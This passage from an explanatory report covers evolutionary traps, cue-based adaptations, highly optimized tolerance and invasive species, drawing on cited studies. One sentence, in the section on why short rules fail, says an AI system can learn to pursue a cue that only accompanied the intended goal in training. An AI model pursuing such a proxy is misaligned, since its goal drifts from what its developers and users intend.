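Here N is the size of the population, χ₀ is the best state in the current environment, and a and b are constants. A new environment moves χ₀, so most cells have the wrong state. In the yeast experiments, the population fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000 over about 10 generations and recovered fully within another 10 to 20. The model reproduced this when states changed at random and cells passed them on. When each cell instead moved its own state in the helpful direction, the modelled population never fell as far for as long before recovering. The researchers adjusted a and b to represent different stages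 of the experiment, so the good fit supports random change but does not identify what changes inside the cell.

Cells might also combine random changes with feedback. Freddolino, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic tuning of gene expression enables cellular adaptation*, proposed that each gene adjusts its activity E by the rule

ΔE(t) = k · sgn(ΔF(t) · ΔE(t−1)) + η

where F is the overall health of the cell, k is the size of the step, η is random noise, and sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. If a gene has just become more active and the cell's health has improved, the gene becomes more active still. If health has worsened, the gene reverses direction. In a simulation with 1,000 genes, this rule brought all of them close to their best levels, even though each gene received only the same signal about the health of the whole cell.

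Freddolino and colleagues then tested living yeast that needed the gene URA3 to grow. They gave URA3 an artificial control sequence with no known site for the proteins that normally regulate genes. After days without growth, about one cell in 1,000 formed a colony. With other control sequences, the rate ranged from one cell in 10 to one in 100,000. In one version of the experiment, the same sequence controlled both URA3 and a gene that did not help the cells, and URA3 became more active than the other gene, as the rule predicts. But a cell in which URA3 became active by chance would also outgrow the rest, so selection between cells could produce the same result without any feedback to individual genes.

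### Why human intelligence reaches beyond ancestral problems

Humans can do mathematics and build aircraft, although their ancestors had no use for either ability in its present form. People debating AI often cite these abilities as a case of generalisation far beyond what selection tested, though psychologists disagree about how they evolved.

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, argue that humans and other animals evolved general mechanisms for dealing with novelty, such as reasoning by analogy. Many evolutionary psychologists instead see the mind mainly as a set of modules that each solve one recurring problem. They object that a purely general problem-solver would face endless possible actions and could not tell which had succeeded. Chiappe and MacDonald answer that motives provide a way to test whether an action succeeded.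 Hunger does not specify how to get food, but a child can try crying, copying someone else or making a plan, and can tell which worked by whether it relieved the hunger.

Their evidence includes an experiment in which the biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string and tested whether ravens could get it. To reach the meat, a bird had to pull up some string with its beak, hold the string down with a foot and repeat. Each movement may be innate, but the sequence was new. Some ravens solved the problem suddenly, without gradual trial and error, and Heinrich concluded that they had tried out actions in their minds. A raven that can do this avoids the consequences of real failures, but the mental trial is useful only if the bird roughly understands how string and meat behave.

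Chiappe and MacDonald also point out that the human brain grew most when the climate was changing most, and that birds and primates with relatively larger forebrains or related structures invent new behaviours more often. These correlations fit their account, but they don't show that novelty was the reason large brains evolved.

Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, objects that natural selection cannot adapt a species to novelty as such, because a new problem has never occurred before. He argues that new problems differ on the surface but share abstract relations that recur everywhere, such as similarity, cause and effect, and the tendency of some things to occur together. In his view, general intelligence is a collection of specialised mechanisms for handling these relations.

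In the fitness sum W(g) from the beginning of the report, the effects of many rare problems add up. Suppose a mental ability helps with 1,000 different problems, and an individual faces each one with a probability of only 1 in 10,000. Each problem alone has little effect on selection, but together they come up about once in every 10 lifetimes. Selection can therefore favour the ability even if hardly anyone faces the same problem twice. Koenigshofer is right that something must recur for this to work, since one mechanism has to help with all 1,000 problems. But what recurs could be a relation such as cause and effect, or the fact that trying things and keeping what works tends to help.

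The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, asks instead how a brain that can do so much might be built. He compares it to the metabolism of single-celled organisms, which make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. Making the extra enzymes takes resources, but it lets the organisms combine old enzymes in new ways when conditions change. A skeleton has no spare bones of this kind, so it adapts more slowly. Hanson suggests that the human brain similarly has a very large set of mental tools and some simple ways of searching for useful combinations.

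Hanson notes that people use less of the brain for a task as they get better at it, and that they can often regain abilities after brain damage. Both would make sense if the brain could do most tasks in several ways, but also if much of it were a flexible learning system without many separate tools, so they don't settle how the brain is organised. His idea is compatible with either account of why intelligence evolved, because the tools could include mechanisms for abstract relations as well as more general ones.

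He also argues that human abilities began to grow much faster once people could reliably copy each other, because whole societies could then search for better practices. This may partly explain how human abilities came to extend to mathematics and engineering. People can use proofs and experiments to check ideas on which hunger and fear give no feedback, and others can keep using the successful ideas after the people who found them die.

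### Time to fail, and a signal that still means success

A search helps only if the organism survives long enough to find a working response. Suppose each cell finds one at a rate r per day and dies at a rate δ per day. Its chance of finding one before it dies is r/(r + δ). If r is 1 in 10,000 and cells survive for 10 days on average, this chance is about 1 in 1,000, so a population of 10,000 cells should produce about 10 survivors. If a poison kills cells in an hour on average, the chance falls to about 1 in 240,000, and the same population will probably die out.

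Yeast experiments have found such a limit. In *Cellular Plasticity Enables Adaptation to Unforeseen Cell-Cycle Rewiring Challenges*, Katzir, Stolovicki and colleagues (2012) put HIS3 under the control of genes that drive cell division, and added a drug that blocks the HIS3 protein. At a moderate dose, populations adapted within 10 to 40 generations. Higher doses delayed adaptation, and above a dose that depended on the strain, no visible fraction of the cells adapted.

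An animal cannot survive losing most of its body in this way, but it can search among parts it can spare. An immune system can discard millions of cells without killing the animal, and a planarian can survive for weeks without a head. But a first immune response often takes a week or more to build up, and a fast infection may kill before then. Vaccines help by letting the search happen before the dangerous microbe arrives.

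The signal that identifies a success can also fail. Yeast cells that resume growth have solved their problem, at least for the moment, because selection favours growth. But cells that fail this test may starve. Binding to a molecule, a lack of oxygen and the relief of hunger are quicker and safer signals, but they are only substitutes for survival and reproduction. When a substitute no longer matches those goals, a search can produce a harmful response that no ancestor ever made. Trying more candidates does not help then, because it also raises the chance that one will satisfy the signal without solving the problem.

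## Adaptations that rely on a cue which fails in new surroundings

Most responses involve no search. The organism detects a signal and reacts in a set way because that reaction worked for its ancestors. Such a signal is a *cue*, something an organism responds to because it accompanied something useful in the tested domain. For example, a bird may choose a nesting place weeks before the insects its chicks will eat become plentiful. It cannot count those insects yet, but it can see fresh green leaves, which usually mean more insects later. Robertson and Hutto's *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (2006) uses a similar example to explain that animals rely on cues because they often have to choose before they can observe the consequences.

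### When selection favours responding to a cue

Suppose that responding to a cue C gains an organism b when a benefit B is present and loses it k when B is absent. If B accompanies C in a fraction r of cases, responding is worthwhile on average when

r > k/(b + k)

r must exceed 0.5 if the gain and the loss are equal, and 0.9 if the loss is nine times the gain.

Detecting B directly would change an organism's behaviour only when C or B occurred without the other. Suppose this happens on one occasion in 10,000, and each mistake from relying on C reduces reproduction by 10%. Detecting B directly then has an average advantage of 0.001%. If the extra sense organ or the time spent checking reduces reproduction by more than that, selection favours relying on C. If C and B always occur together, the advantage is zero, and selection cannot favour detecting B directly.

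New surroundings can change r without changing the organism. Once r falls below k/(b + k), a response that used to help does harm on average.

### What makes an evolutionary trap severe

An *evolutionary trap* occurs when a formerly reliable cue leads organisms to behave in a way that reduces their survival or reproduction. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) uses the term for any such behaviour after a sudden change by humans, and "ecological trap" for a poor choice of habitat. Newly hatched sea turtles, for instance, normally find the sea at night by crawling towards the light of the open horizon. Lights on beachfront buildings can lead them inland, where they are unlikely to survive.

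A trap can arise because the cue becomes stronger, because the benefit it indicates shrinks, or both. In the Negev Desert, a project planted trees where none had grown before, and predatory birds used them as perches for hunting an endangered lizard. The lizards' habitat preferences did not depend on trees, so they kept settling in places that had become dangerous. Robertson and Hutto call this an equal-preference trap, because the animals find the bad habitat as attractive as the good one. In a severe trap, animals prefer the bad habitat, so it draws them away from places where they would do better.

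To demonstrate a trap, researchers must show that animals like a place at least as much as the alternatives but survive or reproduce less well in it. Finding many animals in a bad place is not enough, because stronger rivals may have driven them there. In 2006 Robertson and Hutto found only a few convincing cases. Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017), in *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, searched 594 papers and found 44 that demonstrated a trap, 27 of which had data they could combine.

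Across those 27 papers, the average effect of a trap on survival or reproduction was 1.3 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.7. Traps that arose from a stronger cue did significantly more harm than the others. Severe traps had a larger average effect than equal-preference traps, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the evidence for that difference is weaker. Researchers may be more likely to notice and publish dramatic cases, which would inflate all these averages.

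The damage to a population also depends on how often its members meet the trap. Models that Robertson and colleagues review predict a high risk of local extinction even when the ratio of trap habitat to other habitat is only about 30%.

### Why insects circle lamps

For as long as insects have flown, the sky has been the brightest part of their view, even at night. Most flying insects keep their backs towards the brightest region, a reflex called the dorsal light response, which helps them stay upright. They need such a cue because most of their other balance senses detect how fast they are rotating, not which way is up.

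People have proposed that insects gather at lamps because they mistake them for the moon and try to navigate by them, head for light as they would for a gap in foliage, are attracted by the heat, or are blinded by the glare. *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024) tested these explanations by measuring flight in three dimensions. The researchers glued a tiny frame with three reflective markers to each insect's back and tracked the markers with infrared light in a tent two metres across. Most of the recordings were of two dragonfly species, yellow underwing moths and atlas moths.

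The insects flew mostly at right angles to the lamp and seldom straight at it, with their backs tilted towards it. On a scale from −1 (directly away from the lamp) to 1 (directly towards it), the four groups' average tilt was between 0.79 and 0.84. One of the dragonflies, the common darter, scored only 0.17 in darkness. Its median sideways tilt was about 12° under a bright ceiling and 44° near a lamp.

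Tilting leads to circling because an insect's wings push it mainly in the direction of its back. In a level turn at speed v and tilt φ, the radius of the turn is

R = v²/(g · tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². At an assumed speed of 2 metres per second, a tilt of 12° gives a radius of about 1.9 metres and a tilt of 44° gives about 0.4 metres. As the insect goes round, it keeps its back towards the lamp, so it keeps turning.

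The same reflex produces two other flight patterns, which Fabian and colleagues filmed in Costa Rica. An insect flying away from a lamp tilts backwards, climbs steeply and stalls. One that flies over a lamp turns upside down and dives towards the ground.

In simulations, the reflex alone was enough to trap insects. Over 300 runs with randomly chosen settings, insects with the reflex stayed at nearly the same distance from the lamp, while those without it typically moved away at 1.85 metres per second.

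Fabian and colleagues tested the moon explanation by switching from one lamp to another while wild insects were circling. An insect using the lamp as a compass should keep it on the same side, but in 25 of the 37 recordings where an insect moved to the new lamp, it then circled in the opposite direction. Heat cannot be the main attraction either, because LED lamps give off very little infrared radiation but still trap insects.

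The reflex does not explain why three oleander hawkmoths, as well as vinegar flies, flew over the lamps normally, although lamps outdoors readily catch hawkmoths. Nobody yet knows why insects do not circle under a low moon. The experiments covered only the last metre or two of an insect's approach. In an earlier study, only two of 50 moths released 85 metres from a lamp ended their flight at the lamp, so lamps may mostly trap insects that happen to be passing.

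### Why mayflies lay their eggs on roads

Light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel. Direct sunlight vibrates in all such directions, but light reflected from a smooth, dark, level surface vibrates mostly horizontally, which is called horizontal polarisation. Water used to be the main natural source of horizontally polarised light, and many aquatic insects evolved to use this light to find water.

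In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) report watching six species of mayfly mate and lay eggs on a dry road beside a creek near Budapest. To find out what attracted the insects, they laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed on a 10 cm by 10 cm square of each in 30 seconds. The table shows totals from 24 such counts for one species on one evening. Brightness is relative to that of the aluminium foil.

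| Surface | Brightness | Degree of polarisation | Mayflies landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 651 |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | 2 |

Darkness cannot explain the mayflies' choice, because the black cloth was about as dark as the plastic. The sheets did not differ in temperature. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, so that it no longer reflected horizontally polarised light, mayflies ignored it.

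The light from the dry road was 31% polarised, and rain raised this to 51%. Polarisation on the creek varied from place to place because of ripples, stones and shade, so the road gave a more uniform cue. The road was also open to the sky, which mayflies need for mating, and stayed warm enough to prolong their swarming by about 15 minutes. A female lays a packet of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all those laid on the road die. The trials with sheets did not include a tray of creek water, so they show what attracts mayflies but not what proportion would choose a road over the creek.

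Other artificial surfaces provide an even stronger cue. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Horváth, 2018) reports that glass buildings, solar panels and black cars polarise about 80–100% of the light they reflect at the viewing angles where polarisation is strongest, compared with 30–80% for natural water. Insects may therefore prefer these surfaces to water.

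At night, colour can matter more to aquatic insects than polarisation. Robertson and Horváth hung lamps over trays of oil beside tributaries of the Hudson River, using black trays that polarised light strongly and white ones that polarised it weakly. Most families of aquatic insects chose between lamps by the colour of their unpolarised light, so making surfaces less reflective would not be enough to protect them.

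### How pilots lose track of a steady turn

Humans sense rotation with the semicircular canals, three loops of fluid in each inner ear. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends a small flap of tissue, which sends a signal to the brain. If the turn continues at a steady rate, the fluid catches up, the flap springs back and the sensation fades. A simple model of this is

S(t) = S₀ · e^(−t/τ)

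where S₀ is the sensation at the start, t is the time since then and τ is a constant that sets how fast it fades. If τ is 15 seconds, an assumed but convenient value, 37% of the sensation remains after 15 seconds, 14% after 30 and 5% after 45.

Stopping also creates a false sensation. The fluid keeps moving and bends the flap the other way, which adds a signal of −S₀. After a steady turn of 45 seconds, the total is −0.95 S₀. A pilot who has just levelled the wings feels a turn in the opposite direction, almost as strong as the real one felt at its start.

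People on foot seldom turn steadily for 45 seconds, and they can usually see the ground, so feeling no rotation nearly always means that they are not rotating. A pilot in cloud can feel no rotation during a long, steady turn. The organs that sense gravity do not detect the turn either, because in a well-balanced turn the combined effect of gravity and acceleration presses the pilot straight down into the seat, as in level flight.

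*180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954), published by the University of Illinois, reports a trial with 20 pilots aged 19 to 60 who had never flown by instruments. Each flew a Beechcraft Bonanza, a light aircraft that none of them had flown solo. Blue goggles and amber windows blocked the view outside. The pilots had a turn indicator, but the researchers covered the artificial horizon, which shows whether the wings are level. An instructor took over when the aircraft reached a dangerous state, such as a bank of more than 45° or a speed above normal fast cruise.

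All 20 pilots lost control. Nineteen entered a "graveyard spiral", and the other pulled the nose up so far that the aircraft nearly stalled. The trial measured the time until the pilot reached a dangerous state and the instructor had to intervene. This ranged from 20 seconds to eight minutes, with an average of 178 seconds. A Canadian government safety leaflet, *178 seconds*, presents the average as how long such a pilot can expect to live, although the trial did not measure the time until a crash.

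A graveyard spiral begins when the aircraft starts to turn and the pilot does not notice or correct it. The bank steepens, the nose drops and the speed rises. The pilot notices the speed and pulls back on the controls, which would raise the nose and slow the aircraft if its wings were level. In a steep bank, however, much of the lift points sideways, so pulling back tightens the turn. The nose drops further, the speed rises again and the pilot pulls harder.

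Other factors probably contributed along with the inner ear. These pilots did not know how to read the instruments together, tended to move the controls too much, and were flying an aircraft that does not level its own wings. The trial did not separate the effects of these factors from that of the fading sensation of turning.

Bryan and colleagues then taught the pilots a fixed procedure for getting out of cloud. The pilots first took both hands off the control yoke so that the aircraft's own stability could settle its speed. They then used the rudder pedals to keep the needle of the turn indicator centred, a cue that does not fade in a steady turn. After an average of about two hours of simulated instrument flying, including the tests, they succeeded in 59 of 60 trials. In the other trial, the pilot forgot a power setting and steadily lost height.

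### Why the same short rule can work or fail

The dorsal light response, laying eggs where light is horizontally polarised, and the heat-shock response in yeast are all compact adaptations. The heat-shock response also extends to hazards such as heavy metals. The table compares the conditions in which each adaptation works with those in which it does not.

| Rule | Why it worked in the tested domain | New condition where it works | New condition where it fails |
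|---|---|---|---|
| Turn your back to the brightest region | The sky is overhead | A lit sheet overhead | A lamp beside or below |
| Lay eggs where light is horizontally polarised | Water was the main source of such light | A new pond with suitable water | A road |
| If you feel no rotation, assume you are not turning | Turns were short | A short turn in a car | A long, steady turn in cloud |
| Make chaperones when misfolded proteins tie up Hsp70 | The misfolded proteins needed chaperones | A metal that makes proteins misfold | A poison that does not |

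Each rule is equally long in the last two columns, which differ in whether the cue still accompanies the benefit. In yeast, the damage that the response treats produces the cue directly. But brightness does not depend on being overhead, because a lamp can supply it from any direction.

Fabian and colleagues tested this with an ultraviolet lamp and a white sheet. When they spread the sheet on the ground and shone the lamp down on it, insects flying above turned over and crashed. When they stretched the sheet about 2.5 metres above the ground and lit it from below, insects flew underneath without circling or crashing. Their paths were typically 1.2 times as long as the straight-line distance, compared with 3.2 times near a bare lamp. Both setups used artificial light, which the insects' ancestors had not encountered, but under the raised sheet the brightest region was still overhead.

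The canals of the inner ear and the chemotaxis system of *E. coli* both stop signalling a steady input. This helps the bacterium at almost any background concentration, because a steady concentration carries no information about which way to swim. In a pilot, however, the canals stop signalling a steady turn even though it can end in a dive.

Adding conditions to a rule helps only if they exclude the new situation. Male giant jewel beetles in Australia seem to recognise females by size, colour and texture together. They ignore green beer bottles, which are the wrong colour, but try to mate with brown ones, which are much larger than a female and satisfy all three conditions.

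The same problem arises when an AI system learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the intended goal in training. Predicting where any such rule will fail requires knowing why the cue accompanied the benefit and whether anything else can now produce the cue.

### Learning to avoid a trap

An animal can learn to avoid a trap only if it survives the mistake and can connect the outcome with what it did. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) argues that traps often prevent this. Some traps involve a choice that an animal makes only once. A frog may lay its eggs in a pond that will dry out too soon and leave before the tadpoles die. A train may hit an animal before the animal can learn that trains are dangerous.

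A trap can also provide a misleading reward. Gannets and other seabirds learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which are easy to catch but poor food for chicks. The immediate meal reinforces the habit, so more experience can make the problem worse.

The Illinois pilots could learn because the instructor let them see the dangerous state and then took over before they crashed. They also received a better cue and a procedure for using it. An insect circling a lamp has no such cue or procedure, and a mayfly that has laid its eggs on a road typically dies without another chance to breed.

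### Rapid evolution or collapse

A population can also escape if some members inherit a tendency to avoid the trap. Suppose a population of 10,000 includes 10 avoiders, whose numbers grow by 5% per generation while the others' fall by 20%. The population shrinks to about 55 after 31 generations before it starts to recover. If it began with 100 avoiders, it would fall only to about 365, after about 22 generations. Schlaepfer and colleagues note that a trap can cause extinction if a population falls below a critical size before it adapts. If the critical size were 100, the population that began with 10 avoiders would probably die out and the one that began with 100 would survive.

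Some populations have adapted. Robertson and colleagues report that red-legged frogs took about 70 years to evolve avoidance of introduced bullfrogs, which compete with their tadpoles. A North American butterfly, *Pieris oleracea*, adapted differently. It laid eggs on garlic mustard, an introduced plant that was poor food for its caterpillars. Where the plant was common, the caterpillars became better at living on it. Following the cue had begun to benefit the butterfly again, so its response did not have to change.

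Selection does not always correct a bad preference quickly. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) selected spider mites for their choice of host plant over ten generations. The mites kept choosing cucumber over tomato, even though cucumber had become the worse option.

Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, looked for signs that these insects had adapted to artificial polarised light in western Mexico. They expected insects from built-up places to avoid polarising surfaces more than insects from a nature reserve. In four areas, they set out trays that polarised light strongly or weakly, with and without water. They used the number of cars in satellite images, which was zero in one area and 257 in another, as a rough measure of exposure to shiny surfaces.

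Most species in each area ignored the strongly polarising dry tray, with little clear difference between areas. Selection may have been weak, because an adult that visits such a surface can often still breed elsewhere. The insects may instead have relied on other cues, such as temperature or water depth, or selection may already have removed the species and individuals most at risk. The study could not distinguish these explanations. It recorded only 136 insects at the trays, and only six were females, the sex that chooses where to lay eggs.

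A population's recovery may also depend on how the trap arose. The model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* predicts that damaging existing habitat is more likely to cause extinction than adding a new trap. When people add a trap, the good habitat remains, and animals that choose it can keep the population going. In the model, many populations also have considerable scope to survive through rapid evolution.

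When people set a trap deliberately, even a few survivors may not be enough for a population to recover. Conservation workers eradicated more than 230,000 feral goats from three of the Galápagos Islands. Hunting on the ground removed 84% of them and hunting from the air another 15%, but the remaining 1% were hard to find. The workers then released captured females with radio collars, and later also sterilised females and gave them hormones to keep them sexually attractive. Goats normally join other goats, so the wild ones joined these females, and hunters followed the radio signals and shot the wild goats until none were left.

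## Whether surviving known hazards protects against unknown ones

Shells, immune cells and repair enzymes take energy and materials, so an organism that becomes better protected against one hazard may become less protected against another. Selection favours protection against the hazards that ancestors met, which could leave a well-adapted species more vulnerable to new ones. But every living species descends from ancestors that survived many changes, some unlike anything in their past, which could be a sign of general hardiness.

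### Dividing protection between hazards

The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle developed a mathematical theory called *highly optimized tolerance*. In their paper of the same name, they argue that tuning a system to perform well despite expected disturbances makes it extremely sensitive to unexpected ones and to flaws in its own design.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose hazard i causes a loss of 1/rᵢ, where rᵢ is its share of the available protection. Three hazards have probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the average loss is

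L = 0.8/r₁ + 0.2/r₂ + 0/r₃

L is smallest when shifting a little protection between the first two hazards leaves L unchanged. This happens when 0.8/r₁² equals 0.2/r₂², so each share must be proportional to the square root of the hazard's probability. The square root of 0.8 is twice that of 0.2, so the best shares are 2/3 and 1/3, with nothing left for the third hazard.

| Shares of protection | Loss from hazard 1 | Loss from hazard 2 | Loss from hazard 3 | Average loss |
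|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1.5 | 3 | unlimited | 1.8 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10 | 2 |

Tuning reduces the average loss from 3 to 1.8, but the third hazard then causes unlimited loss, which for an organism means death. Reserving a tenth of the protection for the third hazard would limit that loss to 10 and raise the average loss only to 2. Selection would still eliminate the reserve, because the third hazard never occurs during testing.

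Giving the third hazard a small probability would change the result only a little. If it struck on one occasion in 10,000, the best division would give it about 0.7% of the protection, and it would cause a loss of about 135. *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource*, by Manning, Carlson and Doyle, analyses a more general model in which each share is proportional to p^(1/(1 + d)). The constant d sets how steeply losses fall as protection increases, and d = 1 gives the square-root rule.

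The example assumes that each unit of protection works against only one hazard. If the third hazard did the same kind of damage as the first, the same defence would work against both. The third hazard would then cause a loss of 1.5, half the loss with equal shares, so tuning would have made the organism safer against a hazard it had never met. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* seems to be such a case, since the abilities that let it survive drying also let it survive radiation.

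A defence can also create a new weakness. *Degeneracy* (2010) points out that new components may stabilise a system in some conditions and make it vulnerable in others. Selection can favour these components as long as the conditions in which they help are more frequent and important than those in which they do harm.

### Forests tuned to common sparks

Carlson and Doyle's main example is an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each empty or holding a tree. One spark falls on the grid, most often near one corner. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

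If trees are planted at random, adding more raises the yield only up to a critical density. Above it, most trees belong to one connected mass, and a single spark can burn nearly everything. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, always on the square that raised the expected yield most. This produced a dense forest divided into blocks by narrow firebreaks, with a yield above 0.9. The blocks were small where sparks were common and large where they were rare.

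This forest does badly if the sparks fall in a different pattern. When they fall evenly across the grid, large fires become more frequent than small ones, because a large block has more trees for a spark to hit. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire spread into the next block. In a random forest, neither change affects the overall pattern of fires. Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not realistically represent any specific system, including real forests.

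Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, tested whether mutation and selection would produce the same weakness. They started with 1,000 random grids of 16 by 16 squares. In each generation every grid left two offspring, and occasional mutations added or removed a tree. They scored half of the grids, called hares, on the trees that survived a single random spark, and the other half, called tortoises, on the average over all possible sparks. At most 1,000 grids survived each generation, and any grid that scored below 0.4 died.

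The hares lost their firebreaks in the part of the grid where sparks were rare, which left room for more trees. They usually outcompeted the tortoises until a spark hit that part, burned a huge block of trees and killed the hares. In the main version of the model, the 50 best grids of each type always survived. The tortoises expanded after each disaster, and then the hares recovered and took over again.

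The tortoises' score included sparks that had not yet fallen, an advantage no organism has. But Zhou and colleagues report similar results when they replaced the tortoises with grids that were scored like hares and mutated slowly. A lineage can therefore keep a useful defence between rare disasters just by changing slowly, as long as the next disaster comes before the defence has decayed.

*Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* describes a simulated immune system with a similar trade-off. As memory cells that recognise past infections gradually replace cells that have not yet met a microbe, the system becomes better at fighting common infections and worse at fighting rare ones, even though none of its parts wears out. In real people, deterioration may also contribute to the decline of immunity with age.

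### How much protection against rare disasters costs

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, object that Carlson and Doyle's forest is fragile because it maximises the average yield. A designer who cared more about avoiding disasters would choose a different forest. They represented this preference by giving a fire that burns a share s of the forest the value

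u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

With α = 1, maximising the average of u is the same as maximising average yield. Lower values of α put more weight on large fires, and when α is below zero, the designer avoids losing the whole forest no matter how much average yield that sacrifices.

This protection lowered the average yield only slightly. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the highest average yield was 0.904, compared with 0.900 for the design with α = −3 and 0.888 for the one with α = −5, both of which ruled out the loss of the entire forest. Newman and colleagues also expect these forests to cope better with gaps in firebreaks and changes in the sparks, because the largest blocks are smaller, which reduces the damage from a fire whatever starts it.

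Natural selection might not keep even a precaution that reduces average yield this little. If average yield determined the number of offspring, a forest type with a yield of 0.900 would fall from half of the population to about 1% in 1,000 generations of competition with one that yields 0.904. Newman and colleagues suggest, however, that selection over long periods might favour the safer design. One reason is that when disasters strike a whole population at once, long-run success depends on the geometric mean of the share of the forest that survives. Maximising the average of u becomes the same as maximising this geometric mean as α approaches zero.

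Much of the criticism of highly optimized tolerance concerns a separate prediction, that the sizes of failures follow a power law. For forest fires, the number larger than s would be proportional to s⁻ᵃ for some constant a. Newman and colleagues calculated that a should be 1.5 in a two-dimensional forest, but it is about 0.5 for real fires. Manning and colleagues reply that a related model, for systems with few firebreaks, gives 0.5. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that this kind of model produces a power law only because it assumes several other power laws.

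*Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces the single forester in Carlson and Doyle's model with many self-interested players who make their own decisions. This may be a better fit for a landscape with many owners.

The disputes over power laws do not affect the trade-off in the allocation example, which involves only three hazards and a limited supply of protection. Carlson and Doyle themselves describe power laws as the least important feature of these systems. The trade-off depends on how much the defences against different hazards overlap, and a model that gives each hazard its own firebreaks leaves out most of that overlap.

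### Hazards without probabilities

Every calculation so far has needed a list of hazards and a probability for each. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from what is now called *Knightian uncertainty*, where nobody can give the possible outcomes meaningful probabilities, often because nobody has thought of them. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, quote an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the invention of the wheel, nobody could have estimated the probability that someone would invent it, because describing it clearly enough to do so would have amounted to inventing it.

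Some economists reject the distinction. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that someone can always produce a number, but for a truly new situation there may be no reason to trust it. In the allocation example, the problem would be a fourth hazard missing from the list, not an error in the three probabilities.

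It can still be possible to prepare for such hazards. Carrying spare fuel makes an aircraft slightly less efficient on an ordinary flight, but it gives the pilot more options if the airport closes, the weather changes or something unforeseen happens. Like smaller forest blocks, spare fuel helps with many problems without anyone having to list them.

### Many lineages and a filter

Lehman and colleagues argue that evolution produces organisms that cope surprisingly well with Knightian uncertainty, even though it has no foresight and calculates no probabilities. They contrast two ways of preparing for a changing world. In *anticipate-and-train*, which they see as the approach of much of machine learning, engineers collect many problems, add others they can foresee, and train a single system on all of them before putting it to use. In *diversify-and-filter*, a process keeps generating different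 solutions, and new problems eliminate those that cannot handle them. Their examples are evolution, science and competition between companies.

Lehman and colleagues attribute evolution's success to four things. Lineages have to persist for very long periods, with no fixed date after which failure stops mattering. Life keeps diversifying, so different lineages depend on different conditions, which they describe as bets on the future. Each new adaptation also changes the surroundings of other species, as tall trees did for the ancestors of giraffes, so new tests keep arriving. Finally, mutations can alter any part of an organism, including how it develops and learns.

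The value of variety depends on whether lineages would fail for different reasons. Suppose each of 100 lineages has a 10% chance of surviving an upheaval. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 99.997%. If they all share the same weakness, so that they survive or die together, that chance is 10%.

In one version of Zhou and colleagues' forest model, tuning and variety operate together. Some grids evolved in a habitat where most sparks fell in one area, and others where sparks fell evenly. Grids in the first habitat became specialists and eventually died out when a rare spark struck. Grids from the other habitat, which had firebreaks everywhere, could migrate into the empty space. Their descendants became specialists too, and the cycle repeated. The specialists were as fragile as Carlson and Doyle would predict, but the population survived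 because some of its members had evolved under different conditions.

Lehman and colleagues also claim that individual organisms are robust. Their main example is the zebra mussel, which reached North America's Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. It spread quickly, outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes. They say the first arrivals thrived in situations far outside anything evolution had directly exposed them to.

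The mussels met new competitors and new surroundings, but they still had fresh water, a temperate climate and plankton to filter, as their ancestors had in Europe. Their success is evidence that a way of life can work in a new combination of conditions, and weaker evidence that it can work in conditions that are new in every respect.

### How often introduced species establish themselves

A single successful invader also doesn't show how many others failed. The biologist Mark Williamson proposed a rough "tens rule". As *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* summarises it, about a tenth of the organisms imported into Britain established self-sustaining populations, and about a tenth of those became pests. By this rule, only about one import in 100 would become a pest like the zebra mussel.

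Later counts differ widely between groups. The table combines figures from *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012) and a US National Academies report, along with the weed-control figure that accompanies the tens rule.

| Group | Share that became established | Source |
|---|---|---|
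| Introduced insect species | about 10% | National Academies |
| Insects that people selected for biological control | about 33% | National Academies |
| Organisms that people released to control weeds | 61% | *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* |
| Birds | 49% (722 of 1,466 introductions) | *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* |
| Amphibians | 56% (206 of 371 introductions) | Ferreira and colleagues |
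| Reptiles | 47% (560 of 1,201 introductions) | Ferreira and colleagues |

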